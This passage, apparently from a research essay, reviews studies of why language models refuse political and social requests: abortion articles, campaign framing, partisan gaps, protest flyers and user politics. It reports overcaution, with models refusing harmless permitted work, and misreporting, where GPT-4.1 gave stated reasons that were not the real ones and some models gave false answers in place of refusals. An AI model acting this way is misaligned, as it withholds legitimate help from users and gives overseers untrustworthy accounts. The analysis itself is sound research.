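A better test of subject would keep the task the same and use neutrally worded text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with a system called AI Watchman. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, most of which are research topics listed by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They added 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. Every two weeks, the system prompted GPT-4.1,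 GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each article word for word. It also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation classifier.

| System | All articles refused or flagged | Articles on topics censored in China | Category with the most refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | US political figures |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | Politics and government |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | Topics censored in China |
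| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | Topics censored in China |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 2.4% | 5.2% | Topics censored in China |

Only 1% to 4% of these requests failed, which is low for a collection made up of social issues. If controversy were a strong cue for refusal in general, far more should have failed. But repeating an encyclopedia article is a very mild request, and a weak cue might only affect requests closer to the borderline, as in the worked example with sides A and B.

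DeepSeek's refusals are the clearest case of a model refusing because of the subject, and they were about equally common in both languages. But Chinese law places political requirements on what such models produce, so these refusals are poor evidence that a model learned by accident to treat a subject as a cue to refuse.

GPT-4.1 refused most often in the category of American political figures, especially for articles about Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Those articles are long, so the refusals may be due to length rather than controversy. About 70% of all GPT-4.1's refusals cited length as a reason, even though Dai and colleagues had shortened the articles and tried again. But length doesn't fully explain the refusals either. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of the Uyghurs in China on the grounds that it was too long, yet it repeated a longer one more than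 380 times. Some of the stated reasons were evidently not the real ones, but it's hard to say how many.

The moderation classifier more likely reacted to mentions of violent events than to subjects such as a president or criminal justice. It labeled 81.5% of its flags as violence. The flagged articles included one that described the car accident in which Joe Biden's first wife and daughter died, and others about police dramas on television.

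Abortion provides better evidence for a subject cue. In early September 2025, the share of articles on abortion that GPT-5 refused rose from 0% to 20%. Only two articles were responsible, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the model's replies mentioned dangerous procedures and dosages. The rate for GPT-4.1 rose to 30% the following week. Dai and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 several of the articles 100 times each:

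| Article | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts, GPT-4.1 also avoided repeating "Abortion", but without openly refusing. These refusals recur, which meets the first condition for a learned mistake. The article on anti-abortion movements is the most interesting because it is about politics and presumably contains few medical instructions, so the 75 refusals to repeat it are hard to attribute to dangerous details.

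However, "Skilled worker" is a weak control because it differs from the other articles in length and vocabulary as well as in how controversial it is. An article on another bitterly disputed subject, unrelated to medicine or violence, would have been more useful. The increase was also sudden, so OpenAI may have changed something on purpose.

GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image jumped similarly, from 20% to 60% in two weeks of August 2025, but GPT-5's did not. Each topic had at most about ten articles, so the jump amounts to about four articles at most. Overall, the models differed widely in which categories they refused most, which would be surprising if they had all learned to recognize controversy.

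### Abortion but not gun control

If public disagreement caused refusals, models should refuse equally disputed subjects at similar rates. This can be checked with data from Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026). *Framing the Narrative* gave models survey questions on ten political subjects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and asked for answers on a five-point scale. Each question came with a short description of the user, in 2,700 versions that varied the user's politics, race, gender, age and education.

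The study was mainly about whether models shift their opinions to suit the user, but it also counted refusals. The Llama models refused most on subjects such as Gaza and abortion and rarely on gun control. For users described as white, the rates for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Subject | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gaza | 59% |
| Indigenous rights | 48% |
| Abortion | 46% |
| Ukraine | 32% |
| Immigration | 29% |
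| LGBT+ rights | 21% |
| Brexit | 18% |
| Gun control | 10% |
| Healthcare | 6% |
| Climate | 2% |

Americans argue about gun control at least as fiercely as about the war in Ukraine, and climate policy divides voters in all three countries. If a model refused simply because people disagree about a subject, we would not expect it to refuse 46% of the time on abortion and 2% on climate.

A connection with death and injury doesn't fully explain which subjects the model refused. It could explain the refusals on Gaza and Ukraine, which are wars, and on abortion, which involves medical risk. But it doesn't explain why Indigenous rights is near the top of the list, or why gun control, which has an obvious connection with death, is lower.

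Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the time on abortion but only 4.5% on Gaza and 2.5% on Ukraine, the two subjects on which it refused least. Abortion was also the most refused subject for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (30%) and GPT-6 Luna (17%). These models did not all learn the same list of dangerous subjects, and abortion is the only one that stands out in nearly all of them.

Five of the seven open models in the main comparison refused less than 1% of the time, so they have no pattern of refusals to explain. They are Mistral Large and models from Cohere, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. The researchers tested a sixth model, Falcon 3, on only a small part of these questions. A model can evidently go through safety training and still answer survey questions about Gaza and abortion.

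The refusal rates for single subjects are also less reliable than they look. The study had about five questions per subject in each country, and it asked about gun control only in the United States. Thousands of user descriptions make the refusal rate for those few questions precise, but they don't show how the model would respond to other questions about guns. The rates also count only the first attempt. Llama 3.1 8B refused almost 30% of the time at first, but after the researchers repeated the failed prompts, it had usable answers for 83% of the total, so some of the refusals were partly due to chance.

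Most of these refusals may not be over-refusals. Choosing a number from 1 to 5 on abortion policy means expressing an opinion, and Anthropic has trained models not to give personal views on abortion rights. By that rule, Haiku was right to decline. But the rule can't fully explain the pattern, because it also covers gun control and immigration, and abortion still dominated Haiku's refusals.

Results from another part of the study suggest that the format of the question mattered. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also asked about the same ten subjects without describing the user, and let the models reply in their own words. Every open model in the main comparison gave a usable answer to all of these questions, after repeated attempts where necessary. This included Llama 4 Scout, which had refused 23% of the abortion questions in the survey format. The questions in the two parts were worded differently,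 so this isn't a clean comparison, but the subject of abortion did not by itself prevent an answer.

Models may also refuse requests on a subject that isn't politically disputed. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 92% of the time when given harmless prompts about biological research, though there were only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Laboratory biology is rarely a political issue, but some of it is dangerous, and the model apparently refused much of the harmless work related to it. Medical risk could similarly explain refusals on abortion, at least for articles that mention procedures and doses.

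### Asking on behalf of a campaign

The third possible cue is what the user wants done. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, compared it directly with how contested a claim is. He asked four models to respond to 80 claims with a fallacy, such as attacking the person who made the claim or changing the subject. The claims fell into four groups of 20:

| Kind of claim | Example | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
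| True | Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. | 27% |
| Widely accepted opinion | | 25% |
| Contested | The United States should abolish the Electoral College. | 23% |
| False | The Earth is flat. | 26% |

The models refused requests about contested claims slightly less often than other requests, whereas they would have refused them more often if controversy prompted refusal. Two of the four models almost never refused anything, so including them narrows the gap between the averages. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 54% of the requests about true claims and 39% of those about contested ones. It more often weakened its replies to contested claims with disclaimers, but there is no sign that a contested claim made outright refusal more likely.

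This tests controversy better than the comparison between gun control and abortion does, because only the claim changes from request to request and each group contains 20 claims rather than one subject. An important limitation is that if a model refuses because of the fallacy, the claim may have little effect on its response.

Kanke then put one sentence in front of the same requests: "I'm running a political campaign."

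| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% |

The increases of about 48 points for Claude and about 67 for GPT-5.5 are much larger than any difference between the groups of claims. If a user asked for a misleading reply to a claim about the World Cup, mentioning a campaign could trigger a refusal, even though nobody disputes who won.

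However, the sentence both makes the task political and indicates that someone plans to use the fallacy on real people. A request for a misleading argument to use in a toothpaste advertisement might have had much the same effect. Kanke did not include a commercial version, so the results can't show how much of the increase is due to politics.

Another reason to doubt that these refusals were mistakes is that every request asked for a fallacy, and helping a campaign mislead voters could do real damage. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on political content also allow such refusals, so Claude and GPT-5.5 may have done what their developers intended. The mention of a campaign would then be a legitimate cue, because it changes how harmful the request is likely to be.

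It would become a spurious cue if it also raised refusals for harmless work, such as the leaflet about potholes. Kanke's results make that plausible for two of the four models but do not test it. Anthropic reports low refusal rates on its own political tests, which gives some reason to doubt it, though those tests consist largely of essays and explanations rather than campaign material.

### Which cue the evidence favours

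The evidence favours alarming wording over subject or task as the explanation for mistaken refusals. When researchers changed a single word in a harmless request, models refused less often, including in cases where two judges agreed that the meaning had stayed the same. No one has run a comparable experiment on disputed subjects or political tasks. The effect of wording is usually modest, however, and was measured in open models smaller than the leading ones. The newest commercial models' XSTest scores suggest that developers have removed much of the problem, at least for the kind of wording XSTest contains.

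Political tasks had the largest measured effect on refusals, but only in two models and only for requests that a developer might well want refused. The task is still a more likely explanation than the subject when models refuse political requests that contain no alarming words. Giving the models a political task changed refusal rates by tens of percentage points while the claims stayed the same, whereas the models refused contested claims no more often than other claims.

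The idea that models treat controversy in general as a cue to refuse has the least support. Models refuse questions about some disputed subjects but answer questions about others that are just as disputed. They differ on which subjects they refuse, and several hardly refuse at all. Abortion is the main exception, and GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat an article about anti-abortion movements are the best evidence that a political subject can become a cue to refuse in a released model. But a cue tied to abortion is much narrower than one tied to controversy. A developer could correct it by adding harmless examples about abortion, and would have no particular reason to add examples about taxes or gun control.

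The second of the three claims is therefore too broad. Some models seem to refuse too much on particular subjects, but the evidence doesn't show that they have learned to recognize public disagreement and treat it as a reason to refuse. The essay arguing that the Affordable Care Act weakens healthcare contains no alarming words, and healthcare was among the subjects that the Llama models rarely refused. Of the three cues, a statement that the essay was for a campaign would be the most likely to lead to a refusal.

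## Are opposing political views refused at different rates?

If a model refused requests only because their topic was controversial, it would refuse both political sides equally often. Researchers have looked for unequal refusals by varying the side a request takes, the group or government it concerns, or the user's politics.

### Biden and Trump in 2024

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 subjects, from abortion to veterans. For each candidate and subject, they asked separately about the policies themselves, their positive impacts, and their negative impacts. Each model answered all 270 questions ten times, for a total of 48,600 answers. The researchers then used an automatic detector to find the refusals.

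| Question | Refused, Biden's policies | Refused, Trump's policies |
|---|---|---|
| What are the policies? | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| What are their positive impacts? | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| What are their negative impacts? | 35.6% | 16.9% |

The models refused about 16% of the questions whose answers would help Biden's side, which asked about the good effects of his policies or the bad effects of Trump's. They refused about 28% of the questions whose answers would help Trump's side, a gap of 12 points in Biden's favour. Most of the gap came from questions about negative impacts. The gap favoured Biden in every model, and it was among the largest in the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen.

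The subject of a question can't explain much of the difference in refusal rates, because the models refused only 2% to 4% of neutral questions about the same 45 subjects. Refusals rose for both candidates when the question asked for one-sided material. The name "Trump" can't explain the difference either. It was one of the best predictors of a refusal in Reuter and Schulze's study of early ChatGPT, but these 18 models refused 14% of questions about Trump overall and 18% of those about Biden. Refusals depended on the combination of the politician and the side the model was asked to take, so a count of refusals per politician would have missed the pattern.

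The detector tended to label answers about Trump as refusals more often than answers about Biden, so Potter and colleagues replaced the names with "A" and "B" before running it. Any remaining bias would probably have raised the refusal count for Trump, so it is unlikely to have caused the large gap on negative impacts.

The models also wrote more when the answer favoured Biden. Answers about positive impacts averaged 170 words for Biden and 147 for Trump, while answers about negative impacts averaged 144 words for Biden and 165 for Trump. Refusals tend to be short, so the refusals already counted may explain part of this difference.

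### Right-wing characters and Labour politicians

A British study from the same year found a gap in the same direction. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models on DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests they wrote for material that someone could use in an election disinformation campaign. One request was for a tweet from a left-wing or right-wing citizen, complaining that a particular member of Parliament had been arrested for drug possession. The researchers changed only the citizen's politics between the two versions.

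Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than 10% of the requests in either half of the test. All three were much more likely to refuse when the character was right-wing. They were also more likely to refuse when the politician in the story belonged to Labour, the main party of the British left, rather than the Conservatives, and when the politician was a woman. Refusals were therefore most likely for female Labour politicians and least likely for male Conservatives.

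The same gap appeared in the study's second experiment, which was designed to test whether people could recognize AI writing. The researchers chose a politician and a story that led to few refusals, then asked for the same posts from each political side. Llama 2 and Gemma still produced refusals for the right-wing character but not for the left-wing one.

Refusing was usually the right response, since the requests were meant for a disinformation campaign. The gap could therefore mean that the three models were too strict with right-wing characters or too lenient with left-wing ones. Some of the requests were harmless by themselves, though, such as one for the Twitter biography of a right-wing resident of a British town. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of a separate set of 50 ordinary election questions, which suggests they were too cautious in general. Llama 3, the larger successor to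 Llama 2, refused far less.

### Matching requests from both sides

In November 2025, Anthropic published results from a much broader test, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly in American politics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models, including itself, on whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It counted refusals separately.

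The six models' even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Phan, Kim and colleagues ran newer models on the same requests while developing a training method, using GPT-5.5 as the grader. They published the scores in May 2026 in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*.

| Model | Year of test | Even-handedness | Requests refused | Uneven pairs that refusals can't explain |
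|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 96% | Almost 0% | About 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 95% | 5% | 0% or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 94% | 3% | 0% or more |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 66% | 9% | At least 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 91% | 8% | 0% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 90% | 3% | At least 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 90% | 1% | At least 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 82% | 7% | At least 4% |
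| Grok 4.3 | 2026 | 53% | 10% | At least 27% |

The last column is calculated from the other two scores, taking the even-handedness score as the share of pairs that the model treated evenly. A hundred pairs contain 200 requests, and Llama 4 refused 9% of the requests, or 18. Even if all 18 refusals fell in different pairs, they could make only 18 pairs uneven. But 34 pairs were uneven, so in at least 16 the model must have answered both sides and helped one of them more. For GPT-5.5, which refused hardly anything, at least 8 of the 10 uneven pairs contained no refusal.

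Small differences in the table mean little, because graders sometimes disagree and the models were tested with different instructions. When GPT-5 regraded a sample of the 2025 answers for even-handedness, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, and human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. Anthropic gave its own models the instructions it uses on its website, which include directions for handling politics fairly, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro no such instructions.

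The fall from 96% for Grok 4 to 53% for Grok 4.3 is probably too large for a new grader to explain, although a difference in setup could explain some of it. Grok 4.3's 10% refusal rate on these requests is also odd, since the model refused none of Kanke's requests for fallacious arguments, even when they were on behalf of a campaign.

The refusal rates in the table combine both sides, so they don't show which side the models refused more. They do limit how large the gap can be. If a model refuses 3% of all the requests, the gap is largest when it refuses 6% of the requests from one side and none from the other.

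### How a model can answer both sides and help only one

The same averaging problem affects warnings and counterarguments. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of its answers in the 2025 test. The average would be the same whether it did so in 46% of answers for each side, or in 92% for one side and none for the other. In the second case, only one side's users would get essays that included counterarguments.

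In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticize Christianity and listed at least ten kinds of damage, from abuse by clergy to political authoritarianism. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" on any religion, criticized particular laws and movements instead, and offered to write a stronger critique. Anyone counting refusals would have to classify the second response as either a refusal or an answer, although it is partly both.

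The example comes from their own test of 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and the other with the right. The researchers ask the model, in the same words, to praise or criticize each subject, and GPT-5.5 judges whether the two answers differ in tone and framing. A score of 100% would mean GPT-5.5 found no difference in any pair. The commercial models in the main comparison scored between 25% and 47%.

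Those low scores probably exaggerate the problem because many of the pairs are poorly matched. Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan are a reasonable pair, but the list also sets empathy against logic, drag shows against beauty pageants, and drug decriminalization against the war on drugs. A fair writer could describe the two sides of these pairs differently for reasons unrelated to party politics. Scores also depend on the judge, with GPT-5.5's ranging from 27% to 42% across four judge models.

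The paper also reports results for left and right separately. To get sample answers with a subtle political slant, the researchers told four models to describe about 500 political topics while secretly favouring the left, and then again while secretly favouring the right. A judge counted how often each model refused or slanted its answer the opposite way.

| Model | Failed to favour the left | Failed to favour the right | Left and right versions hard to tell apart |
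|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 55.4% |

Three of these models treated the sides almost identically. GPT-5.5 failed slightly more often when asked to favour the right, mainly on topics involving race and identity. But that 1.9% is only about ten of the 500 topics, whereas in more than half of its pairs GPT-5.5 wrote two answers with little or no difference in slant. This is a kind of soft refusal, and counting only open refusals would miss nearly all of it. It isn't clear whether GPT-5.5 withheld the right-wing slant more often than the left-wing one.

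These instructions also required covert persuasion, which a developer might well want a model to refuse. If a model follows such instructions for both sides, political slant does not strongly incline it to refuse, at least when the instructions come from the software developer rather than an ordinary user.

### Who tells the joke

Some disputes about unequal refusals concern social groups rather than policies, such as whether a model will joke about men but not women. Kim, Son and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (April 2026) by swapping the person telling a joke with the person it is about. Their 80 templates include requests for a joke in which one person attacks another for being stupid. They sent 48,400 such requests, using 33 identities, to five models released in 2024 and 2025.

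The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's refusal rate for the joke in the direction listed and its rate when the two people swapped places. Positive numbers mean the model refused the listed direction more often.

| Direction of the joke | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor one | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
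| White person about a Black one | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight person about a gay one | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Man about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

These are the widest gaps in their categories. Each compares 80 requests in one direction with 80 in the other, so Grok's 3.8-point gap on wealth is a difference of only three requests. Grok treated the two directions almost alike, except on race.

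The janitor case is the most informative because people don't hold rival political positions on janitors and software engineers. Four of the models still had gaps of 26 to 35 points on that pair. For the same four models, the average gap between jokes by Christians about Muslims and the reverse was only 13 points (73% compared with 60%), although religion is far more disputed. The models seem to have responded mostly to which person has the lower status, and little to controversy.

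Refusal rates changed with the teller of a joke even when the target stayed the same, so the target alone doesn't explain the refusals. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 percentage points more often when the request said the teller was straight than when it didn't specify a teller. Naming a blind person as the teller lowered refusal rates by about 16 percentage points on average.

Whether these unequal refusals are biased depends on a disputed view of harm. Many people think that mocking someone with less power does more damage than mocking someone with more, and if they are right, the refusals reflect a real difference in harm. Others think the same rule should apply to every group. People on the left probably hold the first view more often, so conservative users may well see these refusals as favouring the left. But the study did not include political parties or opinions, so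 its results are weak evidence about how models handle requests for essays on taxes or healthcare.

### Which government a protest is against

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) compares how models respond to requests about different countries. The Board is an independent body that reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, funds it through a trust. The study covers 13,524 responses from ten models to requests sent in March 2026 about the leaders and institutions of ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

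| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion of a leader or government | 41% | 41% |
| Material that justifies violence or jokes about it | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference for flyers and poems is statistically significant. The figures include some soft refusals, because a flyer that was neutral or full of praise also counted as a refusal.

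This gap favours neither the left nor the right, since the restrictive places include a communist state and two conservative monarchies. It doesn't match how controversial the leaders are either. Llama 4 Maverick wrote a protest flyer against Donald Trump every time the researchers asked, but refused all five requests for one against King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia. Far more people argue in public about Trump than about the Cambodian king, so a model that treated controversy as a reason to refuse should have refused the Trump flyer more often.

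A model that rarely refuses requests about American politics may refuse more often on politics elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests in Anthropic's paired test, but 16% of the requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 59% of those about the restrictive ones. It wrote every flyer against Trump and King Charles III but none against Xi Jinping, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. In some of those refusals it stated a rule against criticizing any political leader, which it did not follow for Trump.

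Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem the researchers requested, so unequal treatment of governments isn't inevitable. The Oversight Board could not determine why some other models refused more. Each flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, which complicates the comparison because a model could reasonably infer that the user was there and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. The models' opinions give this reading some support. When they advised against joining a protest, 57% of their explanations for restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive ones.

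But risk to users can't explain the results for Taiwan, which protects political speech well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the flyers and poems about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places.

### Who is asking

Models might also treat the same question differently depending on the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested this by putting a description of the user in each prompt. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda instead had scripted users reveal their views over several messages, as people do in ordinary conversation. He registered the design in advance and published the results in September 2026.

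The experiment consists of 7,500 conversations with six systems. In the conversations about abortion, the user seems strongly conservative, conservative, undecided, liberal or strongly liberal, or reveals no political views. The user then asks whether abortion should be legal and presses twice for a direct answer. Each system had 50 conversations with each kind of user.

| System | Answers on abortion without a position | Users who got a position more often |
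|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Liberals |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Liberals |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Liberals |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | No clear difference |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Strong conservatives |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | Nobody |

Timoneda counts any answer that takes no position as a refusal, even if it explains both sides of the debate at length. That makes his refusal rates much higher than those in the other studies. Claude's 92% refusal rate on abortion means that it rarely said what it thought the law should be, not that it declined to discuss the subject. A user who wanted to understand the arguments might have found many of the answers counted as refusals helpful.

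The differences between users are easier to interpret. He estimates that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's refusal rates were about 12 points higher for strongly conservative users than for strongly liberal ones, and Mistral's was about 24 points higher. Claude showed the opposite pattern, taking a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else.

The positions Claude gave conservatives were moderate on average, and some leaned towards legal abortion, so they are weak evidence that it helped conservatives more. Anthropic's rule is that Claude should not give personal opinions on abortion. Under that rule, its refusals were correct, and its mistakes were the 48 answers in which it gave strong conservatives an opinion. Claude treated users unequally because it broke the rule for one group, which is under-refusal rather than over-refusal.

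The pattern also depended on the subject. Claude withheld a position in 96% of its answers on Catalan independence, with no difference between supporters and opponents, but in only 1% of its answers on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Gemma almost always gave the scientific view of climate change to users who accepted the evidence or were undecided, but gave it to sceptics only a little over half the time. It is hard to say which side that favours, because the withheld answer would have contradicted the sceptic.

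A new version of a model can reverse the gap between liberal and conservative users. Timoneda ran the abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 five months later. When the user pressed a second time, Grok 3 took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones, but in only 2 of 150 answers to strongly conservative users. At the same point, Grok 4.3 took a position with 62% of moderately conservative users and 32% of strongly conservative ones. If refusals were counted as neutral answers, the two versions would have almost the same average scores, 5.1 and 4.7 on a ten-point scale.

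### What has changed since 2024

Both 2024 studies found that models refused the right more often than the left. The 2026 results are mixed. Several systems stated a position on abortion more often to liberal users, while Claude did so more often to strong conservatives. Models almost never openly refused requests for a hidden slant for either side.

Some models have probably become more even-handed in which one-sided requests they openly refuse. The gap in refusal rates between opposing views averaged 12 points in Potter and colleagues' study. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of the requests in the paired test, so its gap could be at most 2 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's could be at most 6. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the gap could be as large as 14 to 20 points, so those models may not have improved. The comparison is rough because Potter and colleagues' questions about two presidential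 candidates in an election year may lead to more refusals than the paired requests do.

Tone and framing have improved less. Phan and colleagues also ran their test of 50 paired subjects on older models. In the table, "balance" is the score for treating the two sides alike, and "help" is the average helpfulness of all answers across both sides.

| Developer | Older model | Balance | Help | Newer model | Balance | Help |
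|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 28% | 54% | GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 49% | 24% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 64% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 30% | 79% | Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% |

Claude 3 Opus has the best balance in the table because it gave little help to either side. It resembles Model 1 in the invented example at the start, which refused both sides equally. Similarly, when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions Anthropic uses on its website, its balance rose from 39% to 51%, but its help fell from 64% to 52%.

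Anthropic has published its paired prompts and grader instructions, so anyone could rerun the test and report separate refusal rates for left-wing and right-wing requests. Those rates would show which side accounts for the remaining gap by being refused more often.

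## What else could make refusals unequal?

A model that has learned a stronger cue for one political side will refuse that side more often. Refusals could also be unequal without such a cue. One side's users might ask for more harmful things, the developer might want the difference, or the model might be unable to argue one of the positions or might treat a claim in one of the requests as false. The gap could also come from the way researchers count refusals.

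### More harmful requests from one side

As an invented example, suppose each side sends a chat model 10,000 political requests, and 6% of side A's call for violence, compared with 3% of side B's. A perfect harm detector refuses every call for violence and answers everything else. A second detector catches 90% of the calls for violence and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, whichever side they come from.

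| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for violence | 600 | 300 |
| Refusals, perfect detector | 600 | 300 |
| Refusals, second detector | 634 | 367 |
| Harmless requests that the second detector refuses | 94 of 9,400 (1%) | 97 of 9,700 (1%) |

The perfect detector refuses side A twice as often, yet it treats matched pairs alike. It writes both essays about the Affordable Care Act and refuses to write threats against people on either side of the abortion debate. The second detector makes mistakes, but it is equally likely to refuse a harmless request from either side. A count of refusals in ordinary conversations would show a large gap for both detectors. A model that had learned a stronger cue for side A would also refuse harmless requests from side A more often than matching requests from the other side.

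Differences in behaviour may have produced a gap like this on social media. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. Half of the users had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump before the 2020 US election, and half had shared one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites.

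A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions in the Trump group. The researchers conclude that the gap in suspensions is not evidence of bias but doesn't rule it out, and they would say the same if the political sides were reversed.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) tested the objection that the people who judge misinformation lean left. It used data from Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) where users write corrections to posts. A note is rated helpful only if users who normally disagree with one another support it. Posts by Republicans received about 60% of all proposed notes and 70% of those rated helpful. If Democrats had simply been targeting Republicans, requiring agreement should have narrowed the gap, but it widened. Republicans did not outnumber Democrats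 on X, so a larger number of Republican users does not explain the gap either.

Neither study looked at chat models, and people who share unreliable news don't necessarily ask a chat model for anything harmful, so the 6% and 3% are still hypothetical. A difference in what users ask also can't explain gaps in tests where the researchers wrote both requests, as in *Hidden Persuaders*, which asked mirrored questions about Biden and Trump. In those tests, harm could explain a gap only if one request in a pair was more harmful than the other. For example, an essay denying that the climate is warming has to contain false claims, while the opposing essay doesn't. A model that avoids writing falsehoods might refuse to write the denial more often without having learned anything about political sides.

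### Rules that governments and companies chose

The clearest case of deliberate political refusals comes from China. In 2023 the Chinese government issued rules on generative AI, which Pan and Xu quote in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must also pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could influence public opinion.

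Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused at different rates, with BaiChuan at 60%, DeepSeek at 36%, Ernie Bot at 32% and ChatGLM at 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

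Pan and Xu tested some other possible reasons for the gap. Chinese training text might lack information about censored events, so they also asked the questions in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than where the developer was based. Weaker technology or different customers might also make Chinese models refuse more, but then they should have refused more on every subject, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

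The timing also fits, since ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect in August 2023. But it came out of a university, which might explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that the rules caused the refusals.

A deliberate policy may also cause unintended refusals. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. If so, the government's choice of sensitive subjects led to the refusal, but a filter or the model's training applied that choice to a harmless request.

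The US federal government requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. President Trump set this requirement in an order he signed in July 2025 (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). Agencies may buy only models that are truthful and don't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". One of the order's examples is an unequal refusal, in which a model would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.

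The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A learned cue that nobody intended would seem to fall outside that ban, but the unequal answers might still violate the broader neutrality requirement.

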